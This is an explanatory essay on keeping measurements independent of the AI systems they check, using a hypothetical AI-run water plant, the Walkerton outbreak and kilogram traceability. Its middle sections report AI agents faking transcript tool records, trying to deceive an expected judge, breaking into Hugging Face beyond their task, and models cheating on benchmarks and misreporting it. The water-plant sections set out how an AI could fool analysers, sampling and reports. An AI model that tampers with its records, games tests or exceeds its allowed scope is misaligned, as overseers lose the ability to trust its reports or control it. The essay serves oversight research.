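# Keeping measurement instruments that AI systems cannot influence

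## What makes a measurement independent of the AI it checks

An AI system that runs a process often reports on it too, so the people responsible know the process mainly through the system's account. If that account is wrong, through error or because training rewarded good-looking figures, they may have nothing to check it against. Fields with long experience of faulty or dishonest readings, such as medical testing and nuclear inspection, keep some instruments out of reach of whoever is being measured. Whether this would work for an AI depends on what "out of reach" has to mean.

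AI researchers call part of this problem tampering. *REALab* (2020) gives the example of an AI managing an economy, where the indicators keep improving while the economy itself slumps, and the measuring systems are too complicated for anyone to tell. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) starts from measurements that are reliable as long as the AI doesn't interfere with them, and proposes training the AI not to interfere. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes measurement tampering, where the AI interferes with sensors or data collection, from reward tampering, where it modifies the calculation of its own training reward. For someone who must rely on a reading, tampering is any change to the reading or its record without the intended change in the thing being measured.

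### The water plant

In a hypothetical town, an AI runs the water plant. It adds chlorine to the water to kill bacteria, and every hour it reports the chlorine concentration in the water leaving the plant. US federal rules (eCFR) do not allow that concentration to stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre (mg/L) for more than four hours. The AI reports 0.6 mg/L. The town's health officer is the overseer, who must judge whether that report is true.

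The plant is invented, but human operators did something similar at a real one. In May 2000, bacteria got into the drinking water of Walkerton, Ontario, a town of 4,800. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. O'Connor (2002), in *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*, found that for more than 20 years the plant's staff had skipped the chlorine measurement on most days and entered made-up figures on the daily sheets.

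A measurement channel is the whole path from the thing measured to the number the overseer reads, in this case from the water to the health officer's screen. It includes sampling, sensor, software, storage and display. The nearest standard term, "measuring chain", is narrower. As defined in JCGM's *[VIM3] 3.10 measuring chain*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, it runs only from the sensor to an output element. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Drinking Water Instrumentation Data Integrity Checklists* (2022) illustrate how many parts a real chlorine channel has. In turbulent flow, the sample tap should be at least ten pipe diameters downstream of the point where chlorine enters, so that the chlorine has mixed into the water. The sample line should carry water to the analyser in under a minute. The reagents must be the right ones and in date, and the offset,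 a constant that the analyser adds to every reading, should be zero. The analyser then sends its result to the plant's control system as an electric current, with 4 milliamps standing for zero and 20 for 5 mg/L.

One wrong setting anywhere along this path is enough to make the displayed reading wrong. Water with 0.15 mg/L of chlorine produces a current of 4.48 milliamps. If the control system takes 20 milliamps to mean 10 mg/L instead of 5, the screen shows 0.30 mg/L. The town then drinks water with less chlorine than the required minimum, even though the tap, the chemistry and the wiring all work correctly.

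A measurement channel is independent of an AI if the AI neither produces it nor can change it. Whether a channel meets this standard depends on what the AI can do and what it has access to.

### Four ways to influence the number

**The AI writes the report.** The analyser may show 0.15 while the AI reports 0.6. Entering false readings was also the main practice at Walkerton. On May 13, when bacteria were very likely overwhelming the chlorine at one of the wells, the foreman filled in the sheet without measuring. O'Connor thought a measurement would almost certainly have shown no chlorine left. He also concluded that continuous monitors at that well would have prevented the outbreak. That seems right for operators who skip a chore, but it would not follow for an AI that can access the monitor's settings.

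**The AI changes the instrument or its record.** It sets the offset to 0.3, or rescales the current as above, or leaves the analyser alone and edits last night's stored readings. At Walkerton the foreman, on his brother's instructions, altered a daily sheet after the fact to hide that a well had run without a chlorinator, according to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of the Public Utilities Commission Operators*. (In 2026 AI agents altered the records of their own test.)

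Water utilities already check their chlorine analysers against samples taken by hand. *Method 334.0* (Wendelken, Losh and Fair, 2009), the EPA's procedure for on-line chlorine analysers, requires staff to draw a "grab sample" at least once every seven days and test it separately. The two results must agree within 0.1 mg/L or 15%, whichever is larger. This tolerance is loose near the legal minimum, where an analyser showing 0.25 mg/L passes against a grab sample of 0.15 mg/L. The EPA wrote the tolerance for instruments that drift, and an AI that knew the tolerance could keep false readings within it.

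**The AI changes the water only where or when someone measures it.** It injects a little chlorine just upstream of the sample tap, or it raises the dose on Tuesday mornings because the technician comes on Tuesdays. The instruments are then correct about the water they test, but that water differs from what people drink elsewhere or at other times. The weekly grab sample would not reveal the injection, because Wendelken and colleagues place its collection point as close as possible to the analyser's inlet so that both test the same water. This placement helps find a faulty analyser, but not water that was altered before it reached both. The health officer would have to sample in people's kitchens, at times the AI could not predict.

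**The AI influences which measurements people take and how they read them.** It flags low readings as sensor faults. It reports daily averages, and an average of 0.5 mg/L can include five hours at 0.1 mg/L. It also declares maintenance at convenient moments. For several instruments that measure cloudiness in water, EPA recommends setting the output to "hold" during maintenance, so declaring maintenance also freezes the record.

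Walkerton also provides the most instructive example of this, because the readings may well have been true. On May 19 the general manager began flooding the system with extra chlorine. On May 20 he reported the new chlorine levels to the local health unit, which "took some comfort" from them, in O'Connor's words. He left out laboratory results showing gross contamination, which he had had for three days. The health unit issued a warning to boil water on May 21 as a precaution. Water samples that the health unit had collected itself settled the matter on May 23, when they came back positive for *E. coli*, as the Walkerton Inquiry recorded.

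### Why ten readings can be worth two

A natural response to a doubtful analyser is to buy nine more and average them. How much this helps depends on whether the ten make their errors separately. Say each reading has an error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two readings have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The sum of n readings then has n variances of s² each and n(n−1) covariances of rs² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

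s² [(1 − r)/n + r]

If s = 0.1 mg/L and n = 10, the standard error of the mean (the square root of this variance) is about 0.03 mg/L when r = 0, roughly a third of the error of a single analyser. When r = 0.5, it is about 0.07 mg/L, and even a thousand analysers would not get it below that, because only the first term shrinks as n grows.

A correlation of 0.5 can easily arise. It means that half of each reading's error variance has a common source. For instance, a technician may have calibrated all ten analysers against the same bottle of standard solution, which was slightly off strength. (To calibrate an instrument is to compare it with a better-known standard and correct its error.) Averaging cancels the errors that differ between analysers, but not the error from the bottle. This is presumably why Wendelken and colleagues have utilities buy their reference solution from a different source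 than their calibration standards, or at least from a different production lot.

Dividing s² by the variance above gives n/(1 + (n−1)r), the number of independent readings that n correlated readings are equivalent to. The ten analysers with r = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. The same arithmetic applies to AI judges, models that grade another model's output, which an overseer may use when there are too many logs to read. Agreement among several judges is therefore less reassuring if their errors are correlated.

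Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine models from seven developers made the same errors when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9% of those, compared with about one in ten thousand for independent judges of the same quality. These results may overstate the problem, because the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people and the test deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. Some of the shared "errors" are therefore shared minority opinions.

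Using better judges does not seem to make their errors more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten judges built on small open models correlated at 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from three companies were right 91–93% of the time on the same kind of task, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes that judges share, which agreement among the judges cannot reveal.

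The discussion so far concerns honest error. Ten analysers with unrelated errors (r = 0) are independent of each other, but if they all write to one database, none is independent of an AI that can edit it. A grab sample that the health officer takes home and tests with a cheap kit is noisier than any of the analysers, but it may be the town's only measurement that is independent of the AI. There are separate theorems on how many sensors an attacker can control before the others can no longer expose the attacker.

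### Independence is relative to reach

Nobody can certify a channel as independent once and for all, because the property depends on the other party. At the water plant, each new thing the AI can do takes something away from the overseer:

| The AI can… | The overseer can no longer rely on… |
|---|---|
| write the hourly report | the report |
| change settings in the control system | the analyser's displayed and stored readings |
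| read the staff calendar | grab samples taken on a schedule |
| order the plant's chemicals | the reference solutions behind the grab-sample test |
| write to the health unit's database | any result that arrives through that database |

None of these permissions looks like permission to falsify a chlorine reading. A town might grant most of them for convenience.

Whether a measurement stays independent depends on the AI's skill as well as its access. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the AI alignment theory nonprofit ARC, describes how a measurement channel could fail suddenly after working for a long time. Suppose an AI at a water treatment plant selects whichever actions it predicts will lead to good readings. It can get them by treating the water or by corrupting the sensors, and it will do whichever is easier. The overseers catch some early tampering and harden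 the sensors, so for a long time treating the water is easier and the plant runs well. Then a more capable system arrives, for which corrupting the sensors is easier again. The plant's good record is little evidence of what this system will do, because it came from systems that could not corrupt the hardened sensors.

ARC sees some hope in hardening. Overseers could install many redundant sensors, use other AI systems to look for weaknesses in them, and reject a plan if anything in the records looks odd. But ARC has two worries about relying on this. First, a reading is ultimately data stored in some data centre, and a system that took control of the data centre could erase every trace of tampering. Second, a world in which the most capable systems would tamper, and only the balance of physical power stops them, seems fragile. This argument is theoretical and assumes that the AI pursues readings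 and nothing else. A system with better aims might leave the sensors alone even when it could reach them, but the overseer cannot tell from good readings which kind of system is running the plant. A town that switches to a stronger model therefore has to go through its list of channels again, even if the physical setup has not changed.

### Are AI tests external to what they test?

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2026), argues that most current oversight of AI has no independent channel. Its tests, they write, "are not external to the objects being measured". The same companies and competition shape both the models and the tests. Test questions leak into training data, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4, and models can detect that they are being evaluated. A model can also adapt to a test during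 training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen needed engineers to write the software that recognised an emissions test.

These failures need different remedies. Evaluators whose income does not depend on the developer would address the first, and new questions would address the leaks. A model that recognises tests is harder to deal with, because someone has to measure it during ordinary work or measure a real-world result that does not depend on whether the model has noticed the test. The claim that no oversight instrument stays external for long also goes further than its evidence, which comes mostly from published question sets. A reagent used to test for chlorine, for example, does not change in response to the AI that doses the water, although that AI may adapt to the people doing the testing.

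Gasser and colleagues propose using several metrics instead of a single score, evaluators with differing incentives, expiry dates for benchmarks, and regular reviews of whether a test still measures what it was meant to measure. By the formula above, using several metrics helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. More fundamentally, a reviewer can't tell whether a test still tracks a model's real behaviour without another measurement of that behaviour from outside the test, so the proposal needs an independent channel before it can start.

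The paper's own closing example supports this. The Hubble telescope went into orbit in 1990 with a mirror misshapen by about two microns. Nobody had cheated, but the contractor had tested the mirror with miscalibrated instruments, and nobody had made an effective independent cross-check. The flaw was discovered when the telescope's first pictures of the sky were blurred. Those pictures could reveal it because the light from the sky didn't depend on the contractor's instruments.

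At the water plant, the health officer can make an equivalent check before anyone falls ill. The officer draws water from a kitchen tap on a day the AI could not have predicted, tests it with a kit calibrated against a standard from outside the plant, and stores the result where the AI has no write access. Chlorine is easy to check this way because a reagent can detect it. There is no comparable test for much of what AI systems report on, such as whether the code they wrote is secure or whether a summary left out the one document that mattered.

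## AI agents that altered the records of their own test, 2026

The main record of what an AI agent does is its transcript, which contains its reasoning, the commands it ran and the outputs it received, in order. For tasks with no independent check like a chlorine test, an overseer may have little other evidence. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI found ways to make parts of their transcripts false.

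The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each task names a weakness in a target program, and the agent must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 198 of 898 tasks that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

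They held these discussions on a message board they had improvised inside a shared internal service. The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to work at OpenAI's offices for six days, on terms that let OpenAI redact non-public information. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

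### Why the transcript became a target

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to derive the flags without solving anything, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an AI judge would read each transcript and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to deceive this judge. This effort also led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR classified about 60 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour as mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

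OpenAI had set up no judge or other check of the transcripts, so an agent could have submitted a derived flag and received full marks. The agents tampered with their transcripts because they expected someone to use the transcripts as evidence. An overseer who actually scores agents by their transcripts gives them the same reason to tamper.

METR examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found altered tool records in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. These transcripts show output that the command did not produce, or a command that the agent did not run. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". Every alteration METR found was a small, obvious trial like this one, and it found no agent that had used the method to fake a solved task.

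The 7% figure mainly describes agents that had used the message board, which produced nearly all of the 1,300 transcripts, so it can't be generalized to all of OpenAI's tests. It is a minimum for those agents. METR expects that more of them altered something, because its search missed several cases, including alterations by the agent that founded the board. More skilful alterations would also have been harder to see. METR argues that if any agent had progressed from crude attempts to undetectable forgery, some intermediate attempts would have been found. That is reasonable, but it assumes that whoever read the transcripts would have noticed them.

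OpenAI wrote that none of the manipulation it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both could be true if OpenAI meant only training runs, which the surrounding passage mostly discusses, or if its monitors read a different log. Otherwise METR's finding is more credible, because it rests on specific transcripts.

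### Which records the agents could reach

Most of the evidence about the incident did not come from channels independent of the agents.

| Record | Who produced it | Could the agents change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and outputs in the transcripts | OpenAI's test system, on machines the agents used | Yes, while the system was recording them |
| Raw reasoning in the transcripts | The agents | They decided what to write |
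| Message archive | The agents | Probably, once they had administrator rights |
| Action logs on an outside machine | The agents | Yes, they had full control of the machine |
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Hugging Face | Possibly, for machines they had entered |
| Hugging Face's record of the credentials it had replaced | Hugging Face | There is no sign that they could |

The raw reasoning was probably the most informative of these, even though the agents wrote it themselves. In it, they stated that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One went ahead anyway, writing "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched for agents that planned to doctor their reasoning to fool the judge and found none, although a judge with the whole transcript would have seen the reasoning too. METR isn't sure why, but one of its suggestions is that OpenAI tries not to train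 models on their reasoning, so the agents may never have learned that anyone grades it. If that is right, the reasoning was usable because the agents didn't doctor it, and it could stop being usable once training rewards a model for what it writes there.

The message archive is weaker evidence. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw none succeed, and it judged that they had little motive to do so. But agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the archive by July 19, and OpenAI didn't copy the archive until July 20. METR had no transcripts from those last days.

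METR also checked the two records against each other. It drew 100 messages at random from the archive and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found the exact command for 93 and a likely author for six more, which is good evidence that few relevant transcripts were missing. This check could not detect deleted messages, because it sampled only messages that were still in the archive. A search for deletions would have to start from the transcripts. METR did count messages in the transcripts for another purpose, and found about 110,000 that were apparently distinct, compared with about 70,000 in the archive. It attributes most of the surplus to messages that agents tried and failed to post. That may well be right, but a surplus this large could also include deleted messages.

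Hugging Face was an outside witness in one respect, because its own monitoring detected the intrusion. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents four days later.

The detailed timeline that followed relies partly on records that the agents could have changed. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's description of how it recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13. It took them from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine they had taken over and used as a base, then compared them with its own platform logs. An agent trying to hide its actions could have falsified or erased the logs on that machine. Some of the platform logs also came from the kind of machine that the agents had entered. By OpenAI's count,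 the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, and they gained full control of at least one machine. There is no sign that they altered Hugging Face's logs. The comparison is still valuable because a forger would have had to keep two sets of logs consistent, but the agents had some access to both.

The best link between the two investigations was a set of stolen credentials. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own response to the attack. It had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's internal service in its own investigation. The agents controlled the stored files, but they could not have produced working credentials by chance, and they had no influence over which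 ones Hugging Face had replaced. The match shows that the agents held those credentials but not what else they took, and it would have been impossible if they had deleted the files.

None of the agents reported the attack to a person, though METR's search found between three and six that considered doing so. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert on June 27, during an earlier run of the same test. Staff traced the activity to agents using the internal service as a message board and decided they did not need to stop the run. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on July 19, from a tool that monitored its systems for unusual activity and did not depend on anything the agents wrote about themselves.

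### The reader was one of the models involved

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and the investigators had six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of access that OpenAI provided free. METR's conclusions about the agents' actions therefore depended on transcript reading by one of the two models under investigation.

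METR reported that one of its analysis agents left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and that nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-looking description, the write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reading by the same model is a poor check on the first. When METR asked another copy of the model to review the case, that copy suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

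METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to it. The model had worked with other agents on things it knew were unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged more of it. METR noticed no specific lie but was not confident it would have noticed one.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. When GPT-5.6 Sol reported an altered output, a person could check that part of the transcript. A finding that something did not happen is harder to check, because it depends on the model having read everything properly. This applies to the findings that no reasoning was doctored, that every attempt to delete messages failed and that plans to deceive people were rare. A search can miss what did happen, as METR's first search for deception missed the altered tool records. METR learned of them only on its third visit, after it had submitted two versions of its report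 to OpenAI.

Hugging Face used a different reader, GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, which it ran on its own machines. It did so because the safety filters of the commercial models it tried first had blocked requests that contained attack code. The choice also meant that no model related to the attacking models interpreted their logs. This is only a partial safeguard, since frontier models from different companies still share many errors, as the comparisons of AI judges showed. METR had no estimate of how much its reader missed. It spot-checked where it could, but found the material hard to interpret without long stretches of context. People reading a random sample of passages slowly might have produced a rough estimate.

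### Eleven hours or 270

Cheating also makes ordinary test scores hard to interpret, even when nobody has altered a record. METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is its time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on the same tasks. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

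1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because at t = h the chance is one half. A horizon of 11 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 11 hours. It is not the length of time that the model can work.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

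The three calculations use the same model behaviour and differ only in how METR classified the runs in which it caught the model cheating. That choice changes the result by a factor of more than 20. The interval of 5 to 40 hours covers only how far chance could have moved the result if cheating counts as failure, not the uncertainty about how to classify cheating.

Each option also assumes something about what the model could have done honestly. Counting a cheated run as a failure treats the model as unable to solve the task, which may be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February, reports 11 questions in a web-research test that the model had solved in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran the questions, the model still got eight right. Leaving cheated runs out removed all of METR's data for several of the long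 tasks that matter most to the estimate. Every option also depends on detection, since an unnoticed cheat counts as an honest success.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI, the model's developer. That may be right, but METR could no longer confirm those scores with its own measurement.

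### How often models cheat

The rate of cheating depends heavily on what the auditor counts as cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models from seven developers 23 hacking puzzles from Cybench, a public benchmark, under three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs. When the instructions did not mention cheating, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved it. Only one model never cheated. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles, but only two without cheating.

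Earlier audits of the same benchmark found much less cheating. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it in about 0.3% of logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. These figures are not directly comparable with each other or with the figure from Kouremetis and colleagues, partly because the 0.3% is a share of logs rather than successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues also used a broader definition of cheating and suspect that the earlier tests included some instruction against it.

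It is also debatable whether all of the 37.1% of passes should count as cheating. The models had a web search tool and nobody had told them not to look up solutions. A pass obtained that way is weak evidence of hacking skill, so it makes sense to exclude it from the score, but it is not evidence that the model would break a rule. The other two conditions are better evidence of rule-breaking. When the instructions ruled out looking up solutions, 30 of 204 passes involved cheating, or about 15%. When they also listed the forbidden actions, warned of monitoring and threatened automatic failure, the figure was 11 of 185, or about 6%. Across all three conditions it was about 20%. Clean passes rose from 132 to 174 with the milder instruction, so some of the models that had looked up answers could have solved the puzzles themselves. The 6% figure is harder to generalize because the models were warned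 about monitoring, and a model may behave differently when it expects someone to check.

The audit had the same problem with its reader as METR. Its judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the 22 models it tested, and the judge overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. Kouremetis and colleagues added a simple program that searched every transcript for suspicious commands and search terms, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The program is a better second reader than another copy of the judge because it can't share a language model's blind spots. But it can only search the commands in the transcript, so it would fail if the tool records had been altered, as they were at OpenAI.

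Asking the models what they had done would have been less reliable. Kouremetis and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which found that every model it checked for cheating in cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least once. When the institute asked the models about it, they less than half the time acknowledged that it was not allowed.

### A model that helped repair its own evaluation

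Unlike the models in the cases above, which interfered with a test without permission, Claude Opus 4.6 was given access by Anthropic. The Opus 4.6 system card discloses, in a passage on evaluation integrity under time pressure, that Anthropic used the model to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it. There is no suggestion that the model did anything but help, but software that a model has repaired is no longer independent of that model.

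Anthropic bases its trust in the model on its alignment assessment, the part of the card that examines whether the model behaves as intended. Anthropic found that the rate of misaligned behaviour was about as low as the previous model's, and found no problem serious enough to affect the release. It also found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing.

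This defence is partly circular, because if the model had introduced an error that made it look better, the alignment assessment might contain that error too. But Anthropic also drew on the experience of staff who had used the model and on tests by outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The outside tests are the stronger evidence, provided that the testers used software that Opus 4.6 had not worked on.

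At the water plant, the equivalent would be letting the AI service the chlorine analyser. The AI might well fix a real fault, which would help a short-staffed town, but the health officer would want a grab sample that the AI had no part in before trusting the analyser again. The closest equivalent to that sample in a model's evaluation is a rerun of some of the tests on a copy of the software from before the model's repairs, after people have fixed whatever was broken.

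## How a shop scale is tied to the definition of the kilogram

A grab sample can expose a faulty chlorine analyser only if the kit that tests the sample is accurate. Somebody calibrated that kit against a solution, and somebody else determined the solution's strength. Measurement scientists therefore require traceability, which means that a chain of recorded comparisons links each result to a reference that everyone accepts. Mass has one of the best-documented chains, and it extends to the scale on which a shop weighs apples.

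The International Vocabulary of Metrology, the standard dictionary of measurement terms, defines traceability as a property of a measurement result. The result has it if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty" links it to a reference. Possolo, Bruce and Watters, in *Metrological Traceability*, explain how the US national measurement institute, NIST, reads this definition:

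- Only a *result* can be traceable. A scale, a laboratory or a certificate cannot, and having an instrument calibrated at NIST does not make its later readings traceable.
- The *reference* is a specified standard, usually a realisation of a unit.
- *Unbroken* means that no comparison between the result and the reference is missing.
- *Documented* means that for each link someone has recorded what they measured, with which system, against which reference and with what result. They also need evidence that the system and the reference were in good order at the time.
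- The *uncertainty* is the remaining doubt about the true value, which each link must put into numbers.

### From a constant to a piece of metal

Since May 20, 2019, the chain for mass has started from the Planck constant, h, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. The definition of the kilogram fixes h at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m² s⁻¹. Other definitions already fix the metre and the second, so this number determines the kilogram.

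Nobody can put a constant on a scale, so an institute needs an experiment that leads from h to the mass of an object. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021) describes two. (BIPM is the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris.)

A Kibble balance compares the weight of an object with the force on a coil of wire in a magnetic field. In the weighing step, a current I through the coil just holds up the mass m, so that mg = IBl, where g is the acceleration of gravity, B the strength of the field and l the length of the wire. B and l are hard to measure accurately. The operators therefore also move the same coil through the same field at speed v and measure the voltage U that this generates, which is U = vBl. Combining the two equations removes B and l:

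m = IU / (gv)

The operators measure the current and the voltage against two quantum effects whose sizes depend only on h and the charge of the electron. The charge cancels out, so m equals h multiplied by quantities the operators have measured.

The other experiment counts the atoms in a sphere of crystalline silicon. The atoms in the crystal form identical cubes, with eight atoms to a cube. If the sphere has volume V and each cube has edge a, the sphere contains 8V/a³ atoms. Multiplying this number by the mass of one atom, which physicists know accurately in terms of h, gives the mass of the sphere. A one-kilogram sphere is about 9.4 centimetres across and contains roughly 2 × 10²⁵ atoms.

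The two experiments share little equipment or physics, so they share few errors. Agreement between a balance and a sphere is therefore better evidence than agreement between two balances, which could share many errors. For the same reason, ten analysers calibrated from one bottle were worth fewer than two independent ones.

### Why the metal cylinder had to go

Before 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one cylinder of platinum and iridium. According to NIST's *Kilogram*, the cylinder dated from 1879 and stood in a triple-locked vault outside Paris. Its keepers compared it with its official copies in only three campaigns, the last ending in 1992, and used it once more in 2014. Over a century, the copies gained an average of about 50 micrograms (millionths of a gram) relative to the cylinder.

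Nobody could tell whether the copies had become heavier or the cylinder lighter. NIST thinks both probably happened. But by definition, the cylinder weighed exactly one kilogram whatever happened to it. National Geographic (2018) pointed out that if someone had filed off a corner, all the other kilograms in the world would have had to be adjusted.

The difference of about fifty micrograms between the old prototype kilogram and its copies was too small to matter to any shop. But the prototype was correct by definition, so nobody could detect an error in it. Comparing it with its copies could show that their masses had diverged, but not which had changed. The kilogram is now defined using the Planck constant, which does not wear or collect dirt and which nobody can alter. Any institute with the equipment can start from it without asking a custodian for access to a vault.

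A Kibble balance experiment is harder than comparing two similar cylinders, because it combines many separate measurements, each of which can go wrong, while the comparison requires measuring only the small difference between the cylinders. In 2017, when scientists collected eight results to settle the value of h, some of the results differed by as much as four standard uncertainties (uncertainties expressed as standard deviations). BIPM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) explains that, because of such differences, the kilogram would have varied from one institute to another if each had relied on its own experiment.

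### How national institutes compare their kilograms

The institutes check one another through key comparisons. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest, in which ten institutes each used their own experiment to determine the mass of one or two weights of about a kilogram. They then sent the weights to BIPM, which compared them with its own working standards. An error in those standards would have shifted every result equally, so the standards only had to stay stable during the comparison.

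The results ranged from 51 µg below BIPM's mass unit to 9.5 µg above it. Their weighted mean, in which an institute with half the uncertainty of another counts four times as much, was 10.7 µg below, with a standard uncertainty of 6.4 µg. The disagreements were no larger than the institutes' own uncertainties could explain. Stock and colleagues tested this by dividing each institute's deviation from the mean by its uncertainty, squaring the results and adding them up. The total was 5.5, well under the limit of 16.9. The gap between Canada's result, from a Kibble balance, and Germany's, from silicon spheres, fell from 50 µg in the previous comparison to 28 µg in this one, with a combined uncertainty of 18 µg.

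The ten results were not fully independent. Chinese Taipei's institute measured only the surface layer of its sphere and took the values for the sphere's volume and atomic spacing from the German institute. Its result was left out of the mean because Chinese Taipei is not a member state of BIPM, not because it relied on German values.

China's institute sent two weights, and its results for them differed by 195 µg. Neither the institute nor BIPM found a clear reason, and they agreed to withdraw the outlying result before the mean was calculated and the consistency test was run. This is sensible among colleagues who want the right answer and publish the discrepancy, but a participant who wanted to look good could use the same right to remove a bad result.

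The latest results are consistent, but the institutes do not yet rely on their separate experiments. They use a consensus value, which Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, derive from the last three key comparisons. The three means were 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 µg below BIPM's unit, an average of 14.9 µg below. The previous consensus value was 7 µg below, and the responsible committee reviews any change of more than 5 µg and limits it if necessary. The official value has therefore been 12 µg below since March 1, 2026, so the old cylinder now counts as 12 µg short of a kilogram.

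The official kilogram is therefore about 3 µg away from the best average of the data. This difference is harmless because the assigned standard uncertainty is 20 µg, and accepting it keeps the world's mass scale from jumping whenever one laboratory improves its equipment. Before the institutes can each rely on their own realization of the kilogram, at least five experiments must give consistent results in two consecutive comparisons, among other conditions.

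BIPM also has to know whether its own standards have changed between comparisons. It uses three of its 12 standards only once every five years, three once a year, and six for everyday calibrations. If handling wears down the everyday weights, BIPM can detect the change by comparing them with the rarely used ones. AI developers could do something similar with test questions. If a model's score rises on the questions they use every week but not on equally difficult ones they have rarely used, the weekly questions are probably no longer a reliable measure of its ability.

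### Down to the shop counter

Each national institute uses its standard to calibrate working standards, which are then used to calibrate the weights of commercial laboratories. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) sorts such weights into classes. ProSciTech, a laboratory supplier, lists the permitted errors for a one-kilogram weight as 0.5 milligrams (mg) in the top class, E1, 1.6 mg in E2 and 5 mg in F1. The definition of class E1 still referred to the old metal cylinder until OIML (2025) corrected it, six years after the cylinder stopped defining the kilogram.

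An uncertainty budget lists what each link contributes. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the combined standard uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)

Stock and Davidson, for instance, had to work out how uncertain the 2019 comparison had become by 2025. The comparison itself contributed 7.5 µg, and possible drift of BIPM's standards since then contributed 5 µg. Together these give √(7.5² + 5²) = 9.0 µg, which is less than their sum of 12.5 µg because independent errors partly cancel. Doubling a standard uncertainty gives a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time, if the errors roughly follow a bell curve.

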